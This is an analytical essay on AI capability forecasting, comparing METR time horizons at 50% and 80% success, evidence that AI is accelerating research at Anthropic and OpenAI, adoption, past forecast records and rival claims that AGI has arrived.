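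We can check this roughly with OpenAI's figures for research tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. To get the last two rows of this table, we fitted the kind of curve METR uses to the two success rates in each column, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
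| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in about seven months, compared with 3.8 on METR's latest trend. The 80% horizon barely changed. Naam therefore seems right about growth at 80%, but his case is much weaker at 50%.

These estimates are rough. All four success rates are below 50%, so the 80% horizons lie well outside the data. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved. OpenAI warns that this could affect the figures, and it would make progress look smaller than it was. Averages also hide large differences between research tasks. iXBT reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a model's training but only 25% of those to write code for running models.

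### Is half the time good enough?

The choice between 50% and 80% would matter less if both horizons grew at the same rate, as METR says they have on its own tasks. METR prefers 50% partly because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and one faulty task could change the result.

Marcus thinks 50% is a poor standard for judging a system, and he is right about work that nobody checks. A payment system that processes half of its transactions correctly is worthless. But the success rate a system needs depends on how much trouble a failure causes. A developer can rerun an agent if automated tests show within a minute that it has failed, but if she has to read 5,000 lines of code to find the mistake, she may be better off writing the program herself.

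A single percentage also can't show whether failures are predictable. An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest can be very useful once people learn which tasks it can do. GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks partly fit this pattern. If an agent instead fails at random on half of its attempts at every task, people have to check its work every time.

### Does AI research compound?

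Many of the shortest forecasts assume recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one. The best evidence for it comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

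According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI made it about 60% faster. That gain is compatible with Anthropic's statement in September that it had not seen a sustained doubling of research speed attributable to AI. Some well-informed people had expected far less. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

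The main weakness is that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for the 80% figure, including most of what METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both claims could be right, because a company can also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

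OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. On its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year. OpenAI's researchers also told the company that the main ideas behind its two latest Astra models still came mostly from people.

METR reported no sign of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further. But staff using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive. If AI sped up overall progress by only about 60%, then either something other than staff labour, such as chips or the time experiments take, must already be limiting the company, or the staff's estimates were much too high.

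Even a 60% speed-up won't make research compound unless each generation of models increases the speed-up further. METR did find that AI's contribution was growing. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that date rests on only a year of data from one company.

METR has also compared what AI and people achieve in research for the same money. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model fastest. People had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record, enough to buy about a 4% improvement from people. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5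 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. These are small gains on a problem people had already worked on heavily, and the models are now out of date.

### Do test results predict adoption?

A forecaster who is right about horizons could still be wrong about the economy. When Mythos Preview set its record, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published by Faster, Please!, argued that the result would not by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades even if models keep improving.

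People can also adopt AI widely before it is reliable, as OpenAI's own use shows. In October 2026, its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. More than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, but the agents still failed at most tasks longer than two hours.

OpenAI is an unusually favourable case. Its researchers understand the models, can often check the results by running code, and don't pay the public price. A hospital has none of these advantages. Still, the example suggests that people can find agents useful even when the 80% horizon is low.

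### How past forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress on tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. A single surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43, but the institute describes other results from the tournament as surprising too.

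People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published predictions for the year on 14 January 2026. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative.

Forecasters also often overestimate progress. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

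*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a mixed record. The scenario's curve for the horizon at 80% success reached four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, and Mythos Preview's, in spring 2026, was still only 3 hours 6 minutes. According to Naam, models in the scenario would also by now be doing tasks that take people months, while METR's latest results put Astra at about a week.

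But Mowshowitz argues that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The scenario may therefore have overestimated the length of tasks models could handle and underestimated how much models would help researchers by doing shorter ones. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts, so the original curve no longer represents its view.

### Has AGI already arrived?

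Some people think AGI has already arrived. Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains", according to Mowshowitz. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new models' intelligence extraordinary but accepted that the company had more work to do to make them pleasant to work with.

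| Who | Position | Definition it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI has reached AGI | None stated; the company's charter requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work |
| Noam Brown | GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains | Elite expertise, one field at a time |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI | Learning new skills as efficiently as people do |
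| Gary Marcus | GPT-6 Astra is not AGI | Flexible, general intelligence that is as resourceful and reliable as a person's |

Brockman's claim is hard to defend under the charter, because the Astra he was describing completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. He could reply that the index contains an unusual amount of video and 3D design, or that he was using a different definition.

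Brown's claim is easier to support, because the earlier Astra scored nearly perfectly on the hardest part of FrontierMath. But the claim doesn't imply that AGI exists, since AlphaGo also surpassed the best people in one domain. Mowshowitz says that most people who tried GPT-6.2 Astra disliked it, and describes it as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom.

The ARC Prize Foundation was cautious even though Astra had just scored 99.9% on the foundation's own test in one harness. The caution and the score are consistent if the test measures something necessary but not sufficient for AGI. A person who learns an unfamiliar game quickly may still be unable to learn a job over several months.

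Marcus's definition requires reliability, so a 50% horizon of any length can't satisfy it. A model could complete week-long tasks half the time and still fail his test if it made mistakes on simple tasks that a competent person almost never gets wrong.
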